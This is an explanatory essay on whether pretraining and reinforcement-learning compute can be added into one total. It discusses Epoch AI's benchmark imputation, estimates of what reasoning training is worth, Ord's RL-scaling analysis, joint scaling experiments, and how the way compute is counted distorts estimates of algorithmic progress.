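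People also use training compute to predict what a model can do, as regulators do when they set thresholds and researchers do when they estimate how fast algorithms improve. Adding compute from the two stages for this purpose assumes that moving FLOP from one stage to the other would give a model of about the same ability. Most of the evidence is against that assumption.

### Reading compute off test scores

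Benchmark imputation relies directly on the link between compute and ability. Epoch AI uses it for language models whose developers have published too little for a direct calculation:

1. Collect test scores for the model in question and for models with known training compute.
2. For each test, fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of score against compute. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off near the maximum.
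3. Find the model's score on each curve and read off the matching compute.
4. Take the median of the results.

If three tests gave 2e25, 4e25 and 9e25 FLOP, for example, the estimate would be 4e25.

The method assumes that the model being estimated used compute about as efficiently as the reference models did. Epoch AI therefore kept only reference models that scored at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family. The method would still overestimate the compute of a model more efficient than these, so Epoch AI didn't apply it to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models.

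To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated each from the rest:

| Model left out | True FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6× too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1× too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9× too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5× too low |

Over all the data, including a test that left out the Llama 3 family, the mean error was a factor of 2.2. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model trained with 1e24 FLOP from one trained with 1e26, but not to rank two models whose compute differs by a factor of two.

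Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models such as o1, since their scores may relate to training compute differently. These models use extra compute while answering, and RL may raise scores by more or less per FLOP than pretraining does.

### What reasoning training was worth in pretraining compute

Imputation assumes a model's efficiency and solves for its compute. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI reversed this method in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), taking the compute as given and solving for the gain in efficiency.

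Ho and Berg fitted a sigmoid of test score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They found the point on the curve that matched o1's score and divided the compute at that point by the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, o1's probable base model. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, they put the gain at around 10×.

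The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their base models. If GPT-4o took 3.8e25 FLOP, o1 probably took at most 4.6e25 FLOP. Imputing its compute from its GPQA score would have given about 3.4e26 FLOP.

These figures also give a rough conversion rate between reasoning training and pretraining compute. A tenfold gain is equivalent to nine extra pretraining runs of GPT-4o's size, and reasoning training used at most a fifth of the compute of one such run. On these tests, a FLOP of reasoning training was therefore equivalent to at least 45 FLOP of pretraining.

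That rate is probably too high, because part of the gain came from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ho and Berg treat as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplies that by 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute about half the gain to training and half to extra thinking, based on a comparison of the two modes. If the total gain is 10× and the two halves multiply, each is worth about 3×, and the exchange rate falls to at least 11.

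The estimate has other weak points. OpenAI may have built o3, one of the models in the comparison, on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The curve also leaves out improvements in pretraining methods, and Ho and Berg think this omission could make the gain from reasoning look too small. Epoch AI inferred its listed compute for GPT-4o from test scores, so if Ho and Berg used that figure, an error in it would carry over to their result.

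The gain also depends on the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, so the RL compute did almost nothing to raise scores on those tests.

### Ord's analysis of OpenAI's charts

Ho and Berg's figure is an average over the first, small RL stages, so it doesn't show what the next FLOP of RL is worth. Ord estimated that in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, which the model uses while answering. Each chart covers a hundredfold increase in compute on a logarithmic axis.

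The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. The RL slope was roughly half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute. Ord concludes that RL compute has to grow about 10,000 times to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

The 10,000× figure is rounded. If the score rises 33 points with each hundredfold increase in compute, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300× as much compute. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, the score climbs from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, and at that rate the same gain takes about 7,400×.

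Ord found that o3, which had about ten times as much RL training as o1, reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, and that GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two tests. The GPT-5 result would fit another tenfold increase in RL training, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed one.

The comparison with pretraining is less certain. Ord cites two earlier estimates, one from a study of board games, that 100× more training compute gives about the same gain as 1,000× more inference compute. Converting from inference to RL again doubles the orders of magnitude, so it would take about 1,000,000× more RL compute to match the gain from 100× more pretraining compute, which is about the increase between successive GPT models up to GPT-4.

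If those numbers hold, a tenfold increase in RL is worth a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. But early RL stages were so small that a tenfold increase cost little. Assuming that ability rises with the logarithm of compute in each stage, one more FLOP of RL is worth 1 ÷ (3 × post-training ratio) FLOP of pretraining:

| Post-training ratio | Value of one more RL FLOP, in pretraining FLOP | If RL's slope were twice as steep |
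|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 67 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 33% | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Ho and Berg's high return on a small RL stage is therefore compatible with Ord's pessimism about a large one. Weighting the two stages equally would be right only at a ratio of about 33%. Adding their compute undervalues the first FLOP of RL and overvalues the last.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises taking Ord's 10,000× figure "with a grain of salt", objecting that Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord does reproduce a version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, and it confirms the hundredfold range. But the data are still limited, since both RL curves come from one company and measure performance on AIME.

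Epoch AI's stronger objection is that RL methods improve. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget. In one study of RL scaling, a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. Doubling the slope in OpenAI's chart would cut Ord's 10,000× figure to about 100×. Epoch AI notes that the study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so its slopes aren't directly comparable.

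Epoch AI adds that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference compute let them do before. An exchange rate between RL and inference is meaningless for those tasks. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL makes these tasks possible largely by making longer outputs useful, so developers and users must keep paying for inference to get the benefit.

Ord links RL's poor scaling to how little it learns per FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining. This can't be the whole explanation, because a constant penalty would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without flattening it. RL's disadvantage would have to grow during training to produce the lower slope.

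Ord's forecast became slightly less pessimistic within a month. In his October 2025 post, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability from a further 10× increase in RL. In his November paper, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a 10× or 100× increase.

### Experiments that vary both stages

Charts of released models can't separate the effect of RL from everything else that changed between models. Researchers can isolate that effect with controlled experiments, but they can afford to run them only at a much smaller scale.

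The RL study that Epoch AI cites against Ord is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL recipes and fitted the results with this curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. With B = 1, ten times C_mid yields 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times yields 99%, so the last 90% of the larger run's compute adds 8 percentage points.

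The ceiling depends on the recipe. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Two RL runs with the same FLOP can therefore end at quite different scores. Some recipes that looked better in short runs also fell behind in longer ones.

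The effect of RL compute also depends on the base model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model in the same study overtook an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* likewise found that larger models learned more from the same RL compute.

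Shen and colleagues varied pretraining and RL together, using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning and applied RL on puzzles with known solutions. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived a joint law:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

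Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next move. A lower loss raises the first term, and more pretraining tokens increase g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Pretraining therefore raises the score directly and also makes later RL more effective, so the sum of the two stages' FLOP can't replace the two separate figures.

For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Shen and colleagues used the fitted law to extrapolate best shares of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. The logarithmic rule behind the table above would give RL a similar share, 25%, at any budget. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the largest budget in the extrapolation was 1e21 FLOP, about 1/500,000 of Epoch AI's total for Grok 4.

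The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depended on how Shen and colleagues scored the models. RL clearly raised pass@1, the share of puzzles solved in a single attempt. It did much less for pass@16, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and extra pretraining was often a better use of compute for raising that score. When they repeated part of the work on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, longer pretraining again led to faster improvement during RL and higher scores after it.

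Reinforcement learning (RL) can help even early in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model that had seen only 4 billion tokens improved from about 2% to 18% on grade-school mathematics problems after RL. But some RL runs that started between 4 and 10 billion tokens produced no improvement, depending on the random seed.

The content of the pretraining data can matter as much as the length of training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps. On problems of that length, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided that the RL tasks were just beyond what the model could already do. In another experiment, RL carried a skill over to a new setting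 when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data but not when it made up 0.1% or less, although the FLOP counts would hardly differ between those runs.

Zhang and colleagues also found that splitting a fixed budget between midtraining and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. So how much an RL FLOP helps also depends on midtraining, which many records don't list separately.

### How the count affects estimates of algorithmic progress

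Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If they leave out a model's RL compute, they underestimate the compute it needed and overestimate how efficient its algorithms are.

Suppose an older model took 1e26 FLOP to train, nearly all of it in pretraining. A year later, a new model matches its scores with 2e25 FLOP of pretraining and 2e25 FLOP of RL.

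| Count | Older model | New model | Apparent gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1e26 | 2e25 | 5× a year |
| Whole pipeline | 1e26 | 4e25 | 2.5× a year |

The pretraining-only count attributes to algorithms a factor of two that came from RL compute. Omitting RL from the new model's compute inflates the gain by a factor of 1 plus that model's ratio of post-training to pretraining compute. The error cancels if both models have the same ratio, but otherwise it grows when a gain over a short interval is converted to an annual rate. If only four months separated the two models, the annual rate would be 125× with the pretraining-only count and 16× with the whole-pipeline count.

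In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fit such a rate to real models. They combine 38 benchmarks into one ability score and model it as k × ln(training FLOP) + b, where b represents algorithm quality. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given score falls about 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×. In this model, leaving an RL stage as large as pretraining out of the compute count would raise b by 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12, which is about 40% of a year's progress.

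Including RL corrects the compute total but still assumes that FLOPs from different stages contribute equally. Ho and colleagues estimate k from three generations of Llama models, none of which is a reasoning model, so the formula treats a FLOP of RL as if it were a FLOP of Llama pretraining. If a FLOP of RL contributes more, the formula still counts the difference as algorithmic progress.

They also give an example of how misleading a naive comparison can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. The central estimates of the two models' pretraining compute alone differ by a factor of ten, which would imply a trillionfold reduction over a year.

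A less extreme version of the problem affects published estimates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's compute figures with an independent index of ability and estimates progress of 16× to 60× a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objects that a few models, including Grok 3 and Grok 4, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a breakthrough by comparison.

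Missing data prevents a proper correction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that no existing estimate fully captures improvements in post-training, because too few developers publish how much compute they use for it. Its best guess, after allowing for all training compute, is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

Even with perfect records, it isn't always clear whether a gain came from algorithms or spending. Inventing reasoning training was an algorithmic advance. If it was worth as much as 10× more compute and took 20% more compute, the algorithmic gain in a whole-pipeline count is still 8.3×. The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 was mostly spending. In a pretraining-only count, both would look like better algorithms.

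Pretraining has a similar problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain came from larger compute budgets, because some innovations help more at larger scale. According to Epoch AI, a modern transformer in the paper's experiments was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16.

Stage-by-stage records would also help explain why the pace of progress changes. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' scores rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that inference compute, RL and the use of reasoning tokens all increased within the same few months. One of its four measures, based on a machine learning test that allows only five attempts and no external tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training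 may not have focused on that kind of task.

### The cases for one total and for separate figures

A single total is more robust than separate figures for each stage, because it stays the same wherever a developer draws the line between stages. That line is becoming harder to draw. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses RL to train a model to predict the next token of ordinary text, which is normally the pretraining task. A database with separate columns for pretraining and RL would have to assign that compute to one of them. Splitting a fairly good hardware-based estimate by stage can also require guessing how much compute each stage used.

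There is also no better set of weights to replace equal ones. Ho and Berg's results imply that early RL compute should have had a weight of 11 or more, while Ord's slopes imply a weight of one third once RL compute matches pretraining compute. Either weight could change with the next training recipe or a different test, whereas the meaning of an unweighted sum stays fixed.

The argument for separate figures is that users can always add two numbers but can't recover them from a sum. Applying Shen and colleagues' law requires both figures, as does any conversion to dollars or any attempt to distinguish gains from better algorithms from gains from more RL. The main drawback is that many entries would have a blank or a wide range for RL, although a single total hides the same uncertainty.

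Separate compute figures for each stage still wouldn't be enough to predict a model's abilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for the same number of RL steps. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.
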